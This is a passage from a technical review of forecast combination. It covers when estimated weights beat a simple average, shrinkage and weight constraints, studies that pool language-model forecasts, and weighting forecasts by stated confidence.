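| 1 | 26.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | −2.5% | 18% |

In every row, the estimated weight on the best model averaged about 75%, but the simple average had the lower MSE with the two largest shocks. The last column shows a risk in testing whether the weights are equal and estimating them if the test rejects equality. With a shock of 4, the test rejected equal weights in over a third of the simulations, although equal weights gave slightly better forecasts.

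Real data fit this only loosely. Elliott combined three simple forecasting methods for seven US economic series, looking one, two and four quarters ahead. Since the distant future is harder to predict, the advantage of estimated weights should shrink as the horizon grows. Between one and four quarters, it shrank for six of the seven series. For unemployment, the simple average had an MSE 14% higher than estimated weights at one quarter and 3% higher at four. For GDP, the two were level at one quarter, but the simple average was 13% better at four. A large shared shock cannot explain the GDP result by itself, because it can only reduce the gain from estimated weights towards zero. Estimation error, unstable accuracy or luck must have contributed. Luck is possible because only one of the 21 differences was statistically significant, and that one favoured the simple average.

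The gain from optimal weights is also small when the models are about equally good. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, found that forecasters of US real GDP in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had similar error variances and that every pair had positively correlated errors. They drew random correlation matrices with these features, keeping only those for which no optimal weight was negative. For four to eight forecasts, the vast majority of the possible gains were below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past cases, nearly all the gains were smaller than the accuracy expected to be lost by estimating the weights. With 200 past cases, 90% were.

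The condition on negative weights changes which method has the lower error in one of Elliott and Liao's simulations, which used four forecasts and 100 past cases. With the condition, the simple average had an MSE of 1.534, compared with 1.559 for estimated weights. Without it, the simple average had an MSE of 1.578, compared with 1.520 for estimated weights. The conclusion therefore depends on what kinds of error correlation one expects, and Elliott and Liao's evidence on this comes from one survey of one variable.

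They also showed that, under their conditions, the worst case for the simple average is when some forecasts have independent errors and the rest are nearly copies of one another. The copies add almost no information but take up most of the weight. With six near-copies among eight forecasts, the simple average had an MSE of 1.735, against 1.614 for estimated weights and 1.530 for averaging the best subset found by a search. If a pool contains several versions of the same model, it is probably better to merge them before averaging.

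### When the models' accuracy changes

Past errors are a poor guide to the weights if the models' relative accuracy is unstable. Suppose a user has found the exact best weight, 0.68 on model 1, and the models then swap places, so that model 2 has the smaller errors. The MSE rises to 1.027. Equal weights still give 0.910 because they treat the models alike.

The loss from the swap, 0.117, is three times the user's earlier gain of 0.039. This ratio is the same for any pair of models that trade places, because the old weight is then twice as far from the new optimum as one half is, and the added error grows with the square of the distance. The exact weights are therefore worth using only if the chance of a swap is below one in four, and any estimation error would lower that threshold.

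One response is to estimate the weights from recent cases only. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated a series of 150 observations whose behaviour changed abruptly after the 50th and the 100th. They combined six forecasts in several ways and divided the error of each combination by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the simple average.

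| Past cases used | Regression | Inverse of past MSE | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Latest 40 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Latest 20 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The regression estimates every weight freely. AFTER makes a model's weight fall exponentially with its accumulated squared error, so most of the weight soon goes to the model with the best record. All three methods did worse than equal weights when they used the whole history. A shorter window helped the two simpler methods but made the regression far less accurate, because it had to estimate six weights from 20 cases.

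Changes in the best weights over time are a plausible reason that equal weights often win, but this is harder to establish than estimation error. Elliott notes that there are few documented cases of formal tests rejecting stable weights. Such tests may also miss a change when the record of past forecasts is short.

### Goals, screening and short tests

Qian and colleagues argue that some cases of the puzzle come from using a method for the wrong purpose. Sometimes one model is already about as good as any combination could be, and the user only needs to identify it. They call this combining for adaptation. In other cases each model has information the others lack, and a combination can beat them all, which they call combining for improvement.

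Finding the best combination of models adds more error than matching the best single model. For K models and T past cases, the unavoidable extra error from trying to match the best single model is proportional to log(K)/T. For finding the best combination, the extra error is about K log(1 + T/K)/T when T is large. With ten models and 200 cases, the second quantity is about 13 times the first, ignoring the constants in both formulas.

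Simulations by Qian and colleagues show both mismatches. In one, the first model used the only relevant variable and the second forecast a constant. AFTER matched or beat the simple average, but regression did worse than the simple average when the variable had little predictive power. In another, each model used one of two equally important variables. AFTER lost to the simple average because it is meant to find the best model, and neither was better, while regression beat it if the variables were informative enough. The distinction is useful, but Qian and colleagues accept that users often cannot tell in advance which situation they are in.

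Another part of their explanation is that researchers often discard poor models before combining forecasts, and professional forecasters presumably reject their own bad models before publishing. The remaining models are then similar in quality, which favors equal weights. In a simulation with 20 candidate models, AFTER's error was 5.5% lower than the simple average's when the best 80% of the models were kept, but only 0.2% lower when the best 10% were kept.

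Using past data to pick the best five of 20 models and then averaging them amounts to estimating 20 weights, each of which can be either zero or one fifth. Comparing this average with estimated weights is therefore less clean than it looks, because both depend on past data. The simple average can still be a good choice after screening.

Some of the simple average's apparent wins are due to chance. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, compared the average of two poor models with forecasts from the true process that had generated the data. Nothing can beat the true process in the long run, but when the test covered only five forecasts, the average had the lower MSE in over 40% of the simulations. The difference would have been statistically significant in fewer than 4% of the cases. False wins became rarer in longer tests.

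Short tests can mislead in either direction, so noise alone would not consistently favour equal weights, but noise combined with selective reporting could. Qian and colleagues suggest that people expect sophisticated methods to win and so tend to emphasise the surprising cases where those methods lose.

### Evidence from surveys of economic forecasters

Surveys of professional forecasters are a hard test for estimated weights because they have many forecasters and few past cases. Qian and colleagues used the US survey, with 13 to 19 forecasters and only 20 quarters of data for the first set of weights. They filled in missing forecasts in two ways, so some figures in the table are ranges. Each figure is the MSE relative to that of the simple average, averaged over forecasts one to four quarters ahead.

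| Period and variable | Regression | Inverse of past MSE | Multi-level AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1990, inflation | 1.88–2.17 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.90–0.95 |
| 1968–1990, GDP growth | 1.64–1.83 | 1.00 | 1.01–1.03 |
| 1968–1990, unemployment | 1.69–1.79 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2000–2013, inflation | 5.70–8.05 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 2000–2013, GDP growth | 3.03–6.55 | 1.00–1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2000–2013, unemployment | 1.01–1.03 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.91–0.93 |

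Regression performed very poorly, as expected when estimating 19 weights from as few as 20 past cases. Weights based only on each forecaster's own past MSE did about as well as equal weights, and sometimes slightly better. Qian and colleagues proposed multi-level AFTER, which applies AFTER to three combinations (the simple average, AFTER itself and regression). It was at most 3% worse than the simple average and at most 10% better.

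Elliott and Liao's results from the same survey are closer to a tie. They examined all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had forecast GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. The simple average beat the estimated optimal weights in about half of the groups on data not used for estimation. The groups overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than 6,648 independent groups would. Still, the results should be closer with only two weights to estimate than with 19.

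In Europe, Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) ran a similar test on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. They tried many methods, including trimmed means, weights based on past performance, optimal weights estimated by least squares, and shrinkage. Only a few beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but according to Qian and colleagues it became much less clear when the data included the financial crisis. With this many methods, some will also beat the simple average by luck.

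Past accuracy may still be useful, but together the surveys show that estimating many weights freely from a few dozen quarters is a bad idea, and that cautious weights are usually within a few percent of equal ones.

### Constraining the weights

The obvious remedy is to restrict the weights so that there is less to estimate. A common restriction is that they sum to one, which the formulas above already assume. This ensures that fixed weights on unbiased forecasts give an unbiased combination, whereas weights that sum to 0.9 would turn three forecasts of 100 into a combined forecast of 90.

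The restriction can do harm if each model captures only part of what is predictable. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent influences, each zero on average, plus noise. If each model forecasts one influence, the best combination adds the two forecasts, so both weights are one. Qian and colleagues simulated a case like this, with two equally important variables, which is partly why unrestricted regression could beat the simple average there.

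Another common restriction is to forbid negative weights. Claeskens and colleagues note that one of the optimal weights for two models is negative whenever the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2, that ratio is 0.83. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are 129% and −29%, so forecasts of 100 and 110 knots combine to give 97, which is outside their range. The negative weight is useful because the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, only larger, so the gap between their forecasts helps to estimate the first model's error.

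Giving the worse model a negative weight lowers the MSE only slightly, from 1.0 for the better model alone to 0.977. It takes about 43 past cases for this gain to offset the error added by estimating the weights. Forbidding negative weights would put all the weight on the better model and lose little accuracy.

A negative weight can sometimes make a combined forecast more accurate. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later*, considers forecasters who share some public information and also have private information of their own. Averaging their forecasts reduces the private errors but not the shared one, so the average relies too much on the public information. If three forecasters each take the midpoint between a public estimate and a private one, and all the estimates have independent errors with a variance of 1, the average of the three forecasts has an MSE of 0.333. No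 other weighting of the three does better, because the forecasters are interchangeable. But someone who also has the public estimate can give it a weight of −0.5 and the average a weight of 1.5, which lowers the MSE to 0.25.

Wallis describes how Crowe applied this idea to growth forecasts for 38 countries. Crowe used the latest revision of the average forecast to correct for its excess reliance on public information, and estimated the coefficients on data from 1989 to 2006. For 2007 and 2008, the correction would have cut the root mean squared error by about 5%.

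*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) finds that tighter restrictions on the weights usually increase the bias of the combined forecast and reduce its variance. The restrictions also affect how large the expected squared error can be. If the weights only have to sum to one, the error has no upper limit, because weights such as 50 and −49 are allowed. If each weight must lie between zero and one but the total is free, the limit grows with the number of models. With both restrictions, the limit no longer grows with the number of models.

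These worst-case limits do not show which restriction gives the lowest error in ordinary use. Comparing the fit on the estimation data does not show this either, because adding a restriction to regression weights can never improve that fit. Choosing a restriction therefore requires separate validation data.

A stronger simplification is to ignore the error correlations and weight each model by the inverse of its past MSE. Smith and Wallis's simulation supported doing this. For our standard pair, it gives the better model a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68. If the weights were known exactly, the MSE would be 0.880 instead of 0.871, so most of the gain over equal weights remains. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating the weights adds only about 0.23/n to the MSE, roughly a quarter of what it adds with the full formula. The simpler weights then beat equal weights from about 8 past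 cases, and the full formula needs nearly 70 to beat the simpler weights.

### Shrinking towards equal weights

Instead of choosing between equal and estimated weights, the user can take something in between. This is called shrinkage. If $\hat{w}_i$ is the estimated weight of model i, the shrunken weight is

$$\lambda \hat{w}_i + (1 - \lambda)\frac{1}{N},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 (equal weights) and 1 (no shrinkage).

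Let G be the possible gain from perfect weights and C the cost of estimation. Compared with perfect weights, equal weights have an excess MSE of G and estimated weights have one of C. Because errors in the weights count by their squares, shrinkage gives an excess of

$$(1-\lambda)^2 G + \lambda^2 C.$$

Weights halfway between equal and estimated have an excess MSE of (G + C)/4. At the break-even point G and C are equal, so the excess is G/2, half that of either rule alone. In the example with 22 past cases, the halfway weights have an MSE of 0.890, compared with about 0.910 for both equal and estimated weights.

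Halfway weights beat equal weights when C is less than three times G, and they beat estimated weights when C is more than a third of G. For our pair of models, they are the best of the three from about 8 to 66 past cases. They are therefore a reasonable choice for a user who has 30 cases and doesn't know where the break-even point lies.

The formula is lowest at $\lambda = G/(G + C)$, which for this pair is n/(n + 22). With 10 past cases the estimated weights should count for about 30%, and with 100 cases for about 80%. But the best $\lambda$ depends on G, which the user does not know and would have to estimate from the same short record.

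Ignoring the error correlations has a similar effect here, since 0.59 is about midway between 0.5 and 0.68 and the two methods have nearly the same expected MSE. Forbidding negative weights is related too. Zou and colleagues cite a result that, when the weights must also sum to one, this restriction is equivalent to reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances and then applying the unrestricted formula. Su, Guo and Zhang's method also shrinks the weights, but towards performance-based weights instead of equal ones.

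Too much shrinkage discards whatever useful information the data contain. In Elliott and Liao's simulations, the version of shrinkage they tested gave almost the same MSE as the simple average. This did no harm when equal weights were the better choice. But in the simulation that allowed negative optimal weights, its MSE was 1.577, compared with 1.578 for the simple average and 1.520 for the unshrunken weights.

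## Where estimated weights have beaten the simple average

Estimated weights have a better chance of beating the simple average with language models than with surveys of economists, because there are far more resolved cases to learn from and accuracy varies widely between models. Recent studies report that estimated weights clearly beat the simple average for language models. In the two studies with the most striking results, however, the fitted rule could also rescale the forecasts, and much of the gain may come from that.

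### Pairs of language models against a stronger third

Peng and colleagues used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 language models. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes/no questions. In each group, they found the model with the best Brier score on the test half of the questions, then checked whether any two of the other models could match it when combined. This gave 1,121 pairs.

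Their main learned rule, linear pooling, forecasts

$$\hat{p} = \min(1,\; w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities. The coefficients cannot be negative, and they are the ones that minimise the Brier score on the other half of the questions.

| Share of the 1,121 pairs that | Simple average | Learned linear pooling |
|---|---|---|
| matched or beat the strongest model | 6.2% | 28.1% |
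| came within 5% of its Brier score | 30.8% | 65.1% |
| matched or beat both members of the pair | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| matched or beat the strongest model's calibration error | 24.2% | 68.9% |

Learned pooling had a lower Brier score than the simple average for 949 of the pairs, or 85%. The contrast was sharper among the 97 pairs with at least 4,000 shared questions, where learned pooling matched the strongest model for 67% of pairs and the simple average did so for 12%. The pairs are far from independent because they share models and questions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

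Peng and colleagues also report that learned pooling matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. This is weaker evidence, because a group counts as a success if its best pair succeeds, and that pair is picked using the test data. The largest group has 18 models and 136 candidate pairs. When its best pair was picked in the same way, the simple average succeeded in 8 of the 16 groups. The shares of pairs in the table do not have this problem. If anything, they slightly understate how well the pairs did, because each pair had to match the model that happened to do best on the test questions.

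Another concern is how the researchers split the data into halves. A ForecastBench question can contain several subquestions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. If one resolves Yes, the other must resolve No. In the main experiment, the researchers assigned subquestions to the halves at random, so related ones could end up in different halves.

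The overlap probably did not inflate the results much, because two coefficients are too few to fit hundreds of individual outcomes. Its most likely effect was to give the training half nearly the same mix of events as the test half, which would make the fitted coefficients suit the test half unusually well. In separate runs on politics and finance, Peng and colleagues kept each question's subquestions together when splitting the data. Learned pooling still matched or beat the strongest model for 22% of the politics pairs and 82% of the finance pairs, but they do not report the simple average for these runs.

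### Rescaling as a rival explanation

The coefficients in linear pooling need not sum to one. In one group of older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a coefficient of 0.45, and Mistral Large, with 0.23, for a sum of 0.68. The combined forecast is 41% when both models say 60%, and only 68% when both are certain of Yes. This pair scored 0.152, against 0.180 for the strongest single model, Claude 3 Opus.

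The sum shows whether the models' probabilities run too high. Suppose we multiply all of one model's probabilities by a constant c. The Brier score is then the average of $(cp - y)^2$, which is lowest at

$$c = \frac{\text{average of } p\,y}{\text{average of } p^2}.$$

If the model is calibrated, y averages p among the events it gives probability p, so the two averages are equal and the best multiplier is 1. A multiplier below 1 means that events with high forecast probabilities happen less often than forecast.

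This conclusion also holds for the average of two calibrated models. If the average of $p^2$ is $a$ for both models and the average of $p_1 p_2$ is $b$, the best multiplier for their simple average is $2a/(a + b)$. Since $b$ cannot exceed $a$, the multiplier is at least 1. So a sum of 0.68 is a sign that the models forecast too high, and learned pooling corrects this while weighting them.

The best pairs in the 16 groups fall into two clusters according to the sum of their coefficients. In nine groups the sum is between 0.66 and 0.80, and eight of those pairs matched or beat the strongest model. In the other seven, which contain mostly newer models, the sum is between 0.99 and 1.06, and only three pairs matched or beat the strongest model. One of those three pairs had coefficients of 0.53 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is almost the simple average. All nine groups in the version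 with 4,000 shared questions, where learned pooling did best, have sums between 0.66 and 0.80.

The comparison with a second learned rule, log-odds pooling, also suggests that rescaling matters. This rule converts each probability to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 50%, then fits the coefficients and converts the result back to a probability. Coefficients that sum to less than one therefore pull the forecast towards 50%, whereas in linear pooling they pull it towards zero. In the group with Claude 3 Opus, linear pooling matched or beat the strongest model for 27 of 28 pairs, and log-odds pooling did so for only 2. Giving the better model more weight cannot explain this difference, because both rules can do that. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities does not explain most of it either, since the equal-weight versions of the two rules had similar success rates across all 1,121 pairs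 (6.2% for linear and 4.6% for log-odds).

In one finance group, the fitted coefficients were 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for the other model in the pair. The winning combination was therefore just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its probabilities nearly halved. It scored 0.201, while the strongest model in the group scored 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%.

Peng and colleagues tested whether recalibrating individual models could explain the gains. They recalibrated each of the weaker models with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds, and took the best recalibrated model in each group. It matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of 16 groups, compared with 11 for the best pair. It matched or beat the best pair in only 2 groups. They conclude that recalibrating individual models does not explain the gains in general.

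That seems right, but the control is not enough to show that unequal weights were what helped. Averaging two models reduces error even with equal weights, so a single recalibrated model starts at a disadvantage. There were also fewer single models to try than pairs, as the largest group has 17 weaker models but 136 pairs. Peng and colleagues do not report the natural comparison, the simple average multiplied by one fitted constant, which would separate the benefit of rescaling from the benefit of weighting. They also do not recalibrate the strongest model, so they compare its original probabilities with corrected ones from the pairs.

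### Fifteen models and 94 questions

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models without web search for probabilities on questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction site. Some models might have seen the answers to older questions in training, so the main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Douven trained two rules on 160 earlier questions: a logistic regression, which fits one coefficient per model, and a small neural network.

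| Forecast | Brier score | Chance of ranking a Yes above a No |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 63% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 66% |
| Simple average | 0.313 | 50% |
| Median | 0.343 | not given |

Both learned rules beat the simple average and every individual model. But the simple average, which scored 0.313, and all 15 models did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.250. The improvement from 0.313 to 0.250 accounts for seven eighths of the logistic regression's gain over the simple average. The neural network also scored worse than 0.250.

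The question-by-question results fit this reading. The regression beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from avoiding large errors. Always answering 50% would also have beaten the simple average on 46 questions, because the simple average was on the right side of 50% for the other 48.

The learned rules did more than pull forecasts towards 50%, however. The last column of the table gives the probability that a rule assigns a higher forecast to a randomly chosen Yes question than to a randomly chosen No question. Pulling every forecast towards 50% leaves this ranking unchanged, so the rise from 50% to 63% must have another source. With 94 questions the standard error is about 6 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The neural network also beat the simple average on 62 questions, whereas pulling the average towards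 50% could have improved the forecast on at most 46.

Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. Nine of the regression's 15 coefficients were negative, and models whose errors differed more from the others' tended to get larger coefficients, positive or negative. How accurate a model was made almost no difference. Douven also searched for simple formulas that imitate the neural network, and found one that uses only two models:

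$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p_{\text{Gemini Pro}} - p_{\text{Claude Haiku}})}}.$$

This formula scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, nearly as good as the regression. Douven reads this as a sign that a few complementary error patterns are enough. But the formula gives 50% whenever the two models agree and can never go below 27% or above 73%, so it has a built-in pull towards 50%. The search also used 48 of the 94 test questions, so the score is less impressive than it looks.

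Training on the 160 older questions may have put the learned rules at a disadvantage. Most models were noticeably more accurate on questions that resolved before their training data ended, presumably because they had seen some of the answers. The rules' coefficients therefore reflect different errors from those the models make on new questions. Douven suggests collecting 200 to 300 uncontaminated questions, which would be enough to train the rules as well as test them.

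### Adding a language model to a market price

Rescaling cannot explain a gain if the weights must sum to one. *AIA Forecaster* reports a regression that combines the system's forecasts with prediction-market prices, using two non-negative weights that sum to one. The researchers fitted the weights on all questions but one, forecast the remaining question, and repeated this for each question.

They did not report the equal-weight average, but the published figures are enough to estimate it. If the forecaster has Brier score F, the market has M, and S is the average squared difference between their forecasts, a combination with weight w on the forecaster scores

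$$wF + (1-w)M - w(1-w)S.$$

This is lowest at w = (M − F + S)/(2S), so the published weights and scores determine S. S is about 0.044 for the larger set of questions and 0.029 for the smaller one.

| Questions | Forecaster | Market | Weights (forecaster, market) | Fitted combination | Equal weights (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 33%, 67% | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 76 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 87%, 14% | 0.079 | 0.079 |

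On the 1,610 questions, the combination beat both the forecaster and the market. This is good evidence that a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecasts, but poor evidence for estimated weights, because equal weights would have achieved most of the gain.

On the 76 questions, the fitted combination was worse than the forecaster alone. The regression had too little data to estimate the weights precisely, and the 95% interval for the forecaster's weight ran from 42% to 100%. Equal weights would have done no better than the fitted ones, since the forecaster was much more accurate than the market on these questions.

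The larger sample also has a weakness. Its 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each at five dates, so the evidence is closer to 322 cases than to 1,610. When the researchers left out one question, the other four from the same market, with the same outcome, usually remained in the data used to fit the weights. This should make little difference to the score because there was only one free weight.

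### Epidemics, voltage and share prices

Outside language models, the recent evidence for estimated weights is weaker. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) combines ten models of daily US COVID-19 cases over three waves of the epidemic. The weights come from algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines. The algorithms shift weight towards models with small recent errors but keep trying the others.

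They tested 12 settings, which differed in the wave, the amount of past data and how far ahead the models forecast. The main measure was the weighted interval score, which is used to judge a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores lower when its ranges are narrow and contain the actual outcome. The table shows averages over the 12 settings. EXP3 did best of the bandit algorithms.

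| Method | Interval score | Root mean squared error | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, one model drawn at random each day | 24,439 | 42,718 | 91% |
| EXP3, weighted average | 24,773 | 41,817 | 82% |
| Weights inverse to past interval score | 24,915 | 40,029 | 76% |
| Exponential smoothing alone | 25,152 | 37,794 | 53% |
| Simple average | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76% |

The best EXP3 version had better uncertainty ranges than the simple average (its interval score was 3.7% lower) but a worse central forecast (its root mean squared error was 3.6% higher). This is probably because it draws a model at random for each day instead of averaging the models, so its ranges include the disagreement between them. Its ranges were 76% wider than the simple average's. Karami and colleagues did not test random draws with equal probabilities, which might have given much of the same benefit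 without learned weights.

The EXP3 version that averages the models is a fairer test of the weights. Its interval score was lower than the simple average's in 9 of the 12 settings and 2.4% lower overall, but its root mean squared error was 1.4% higher. Only one weighted combination in the table beat the simple average on both measures, and it used the simplest method, weights inverse to past scores. But exponential smoothing, a single method whose forecast is a weighted average of recent values, had the lowest root mean squared error of all.

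With only ten days of past data, a single model had the best interval score in all six settings. With 30 to 80 days, the averaging version of EXP3 had the best score in three of the six. These results used the final case counts. Forecasters during the pandemic had to use recent figures that might later change, which would make recent errors a less reliable guide for setting the weights.

*Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* tests every combination of eight models on 716 weekly series of voltage disturbances in the German and Estonian grids, using the simple average, the median and two kinds of performance weights. The median of four models did best, with an average percentage error of 17.68%. Weighting the same four models by accuracy rank gave 17.74%, and weighting them by the inverse of past error gave 17.77%. No combination using the simple average ranked in the top five.

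The weights appear to come from errors in the same 52 weeks that the researchers used for the test. This would have given the weighted average an unfair advantage, but it was still less accurate than the median. The weights based on error were also almost equal. The four models' errors ranged from 18.2% to 20.9%, which gives weights between 23% and 26%. When the models' errors are this close, weighting by inverse error is nearly the same as taking the simple average.

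Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights minimise the error variance if, and only if, every row in the table of the models' error variances and covariances has the same total. For two models, this means equal variances. With three or more, a less accurate model can warrant an equal weight if its errors are less like the others'. Suppose models A and B each have an error variance of 1, their errors have a covariance of 0.5, and each has a covariance of 0.2 with model C. The rows for A and B each add up to 1.7. If C's error variance is 1.3, its row also adds up to 1.7, so C should get a third of the weight although its variance is 30% higher.

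Feng and colleagues forecast how much US shares would return above Treasury bills, using 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019. Their method estimates optimal weights on one period, then uses a second period to set how far to shrink them towards equal weights. For forecasts one month ahead, it shrank the weights almost completely and did better than any of the alternatives. At three and six months, no method dominated. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimised weights did best.

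These results may fit Elliott's argument about unforeseeable shocks, although they seem to contradict it because the distant future is usually harder to predict. The forecasts are of the average return over the whole period, and much of the monthly noise cancels in a 24-month average, which makes good weights easier to estimate. The long-horizon evidence is thin because 24 years contain only 12 separate periods of 24 months. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2024, their method still did best at one month, but the gains were smaller.

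### When the weights are worth estimating

The studies differ in subject and method, but the accuracy gap between the models matters in all of them. For two models, the most that unequal weights summing to one can gain over equal weights is

$$\frac{(\text{difference between the two MSEs})^2}{4 \times \text{average squared difference between the forecasts}}.$$

The gain from weighting grows with the square of the gap in accuracy, so if the forecasts disagree by the same amount, doubling the gap quadruples the gain. The gain is about 0.001 for the AIA Forecaster and the market on the 1,610 questions, and about 0.00005 in the 2020 election comparison, where the model and the market were almost equally accurate. A user can calculate the gain from two past scores before estimating any weights, and will often find it too small to be worth pursuing.

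Even a large gap is useful only if it lasts, and the studies test this least. Peng and colleagues divided their questions at random, so the training and test halves come from the same period. The AIA Forecaster's regression also ignored the order of events. Neither study shows that weights learned this year will suit next year's questions, when some models will probably have new versions. Douven's design went from earlier questions to later ones, but most of the measured gain did not depend on good weights.

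A stable bias takes little data to correct. If the simple average has bias b and error variance v, estimating the bias from n past cases and subtracting it removes $b^2$ from the MSE and adds about v/n, so the correction lowers the MSE once n exceeds $v/b^2$. When the bias is half the standard deviation of the errors, the correction breaks even at four cases, whereas estimated weights for the pair of models in the previous section broke even at about 22.

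Multiplying all the forecasts by a constant is a similar correction that also requires estimating only one number. Neither correction requires unequal weights. When the models are biased, it therefore makes sense to correct the simple average first and then check on separate validation data whether unequal weights still improve it. Hundreds of resolved questions provide enough data for both steps.

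## Weighting each forecast by its stated confidence

Two models with identical track records should sometimes get different weights on a given case. Suppose their errors are independent and unbiased. On half of the cases the first model has an error variance of 1 and the second has 4, and on the other half the variances are swapped. Each model then has an MSE of 2.5, so weights estimated from past errors should be about equal. The simple average has an MSE of 1.25, which no other fixed weights can beat. But if we knew which model was more reliable on each case, we could give it 80% of the weight and reduce the MSE to 0.80.

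A confidence-weighted average tries to get this gain by relying on each model's own statement of its error variance.

### Why the weights use one over the variance

As the first section explained, inverse-variance weights minimise the variance of the combined forecast if the errors are independent and unbiased. To check this, move a tiny amount of weight $\delta$ from model j to model i. The variance changes by about

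$$2\delta\,(w_i s_i^2 - w_j s_j^2).$$

This is zero for every pair of models when each weight is proportional to $1/s_i^2$. With any other weights, moving some weight in one direction or the other lowers the variance. The best weights give

$$\text{lowest variance} = \frac{1}{1/s_1^2 + \dots + 1/s_N^2}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of the models' variances divided by N, whereas for the simple average it is the ordinary mean divided by N. The two means are close unless the variances differ a lot. If one model's standard deviation is twice the other's, as in the example, weighting cuts the MSE by 36%. If it is only 20% larger, weighting cuts the MSE by 3%.

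When errors are correlated, the best weights are more unequal. With an error correlation of 0.5 in the example, the best weight on the more confident model is 100%, for an MSE of 1.0. The inverse-variance weights ignore the correlation and give an MSE of 1.12, which is far better than the simple average (1.75) but worse than using the more confident model alone. The inverse-variance formula also gives a variance of 0.80 for the combined forecast, which is too low. Above a correlation of 0.5, the less confident model should get a negative weight.

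Nobody can estimate a new set of correlations for every case. Su and colleagues describe a shortcut by Soule and colleagues (2024), who keep a separate variance for each forecaster but assume the same correlation r for every pair. With stated variances, the weights are then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s_i}\left(\frac{1}{s_i} - \frac{r}{1+(N-1)r}\sum_j \frac{1}{s_j}\right).$$

For the storm in the first section, a correlation of 0.3 changes the weights on A, B and C from 76%, 19% and 5% to 91%, 12% and −3%. The combined forecast moves from 93.3 to 90.4 knots, further from the simple average of 103.3. If A is overconfident, its weight was already too high, and the correlation raises it further.

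### Where confidence comes from

People use the word "confidence" for several quantities, and not all of them estimate the size of a model's error.

| Source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive variance | Spread of the outcomes that the model treats as likely | Faults in the model's own assumptions |
| Spread over repeated runs | How much the answer changes by chance from run to run | Mistakes that every run makes |
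| Distance of a probability from 50% | How nearly certain the event is, according to the model | How much evidence is behind the forecast |
| Self-reported rating | How certain the model's answer sounds, on a scale | Any fixed link to error |

Predictive variance fits the formula most directly. The network in *In-Context Learning for System Identification* outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each time step. It is trained to give high probability to the actual outputs, which penalises standard deviations that are too small or too large. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) describes another version, which weights each model by how far its data have reduced its variance below the starting value, so a model with no relevant data gets almost no weight.

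The spread over repeated runs can be much smaller than the error. Judging from the scores in Yuan and colleagues' test with GPT-5.1, the ten runs typically differed from their mean by about 10 percentage points, while the mean differed from the outcomes by about 38 points. Much of that error is unavoidable on yes/no questions, but ten runs that agreed on a bad forecast would show no spread.

When a model is calibrated, the expected squared error of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which falls as the forecast moves away from 50%, from 0.25 at 50% to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A forecast near 50% does not show that the model is ignorant, because 50% is the best possible forecast for some events, such as a coin toss. An extreme forecast shows that the model is well informed only if the model is calibrated.

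In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three measures of a model's confidence. They asked 14 language models to pick the better of two answers in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The measures were the model's own rating from 0 to 100, how often its most common answer came up when the question was repeated ten times, and the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. GPT-4.1 was right about 63% of the time with each method, but its calibration error was 26 points with the rating, 35 with repetition and 34 with the answer probability. Repetition did worst because the model tended to give the same answer every time, whether it was right or wrong.

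But weighting requires more than a low average calibration error. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports 70% confidence can be perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster in the first section who said 30% every time, but its confidence gives no reason to change its weight from one case to the next.

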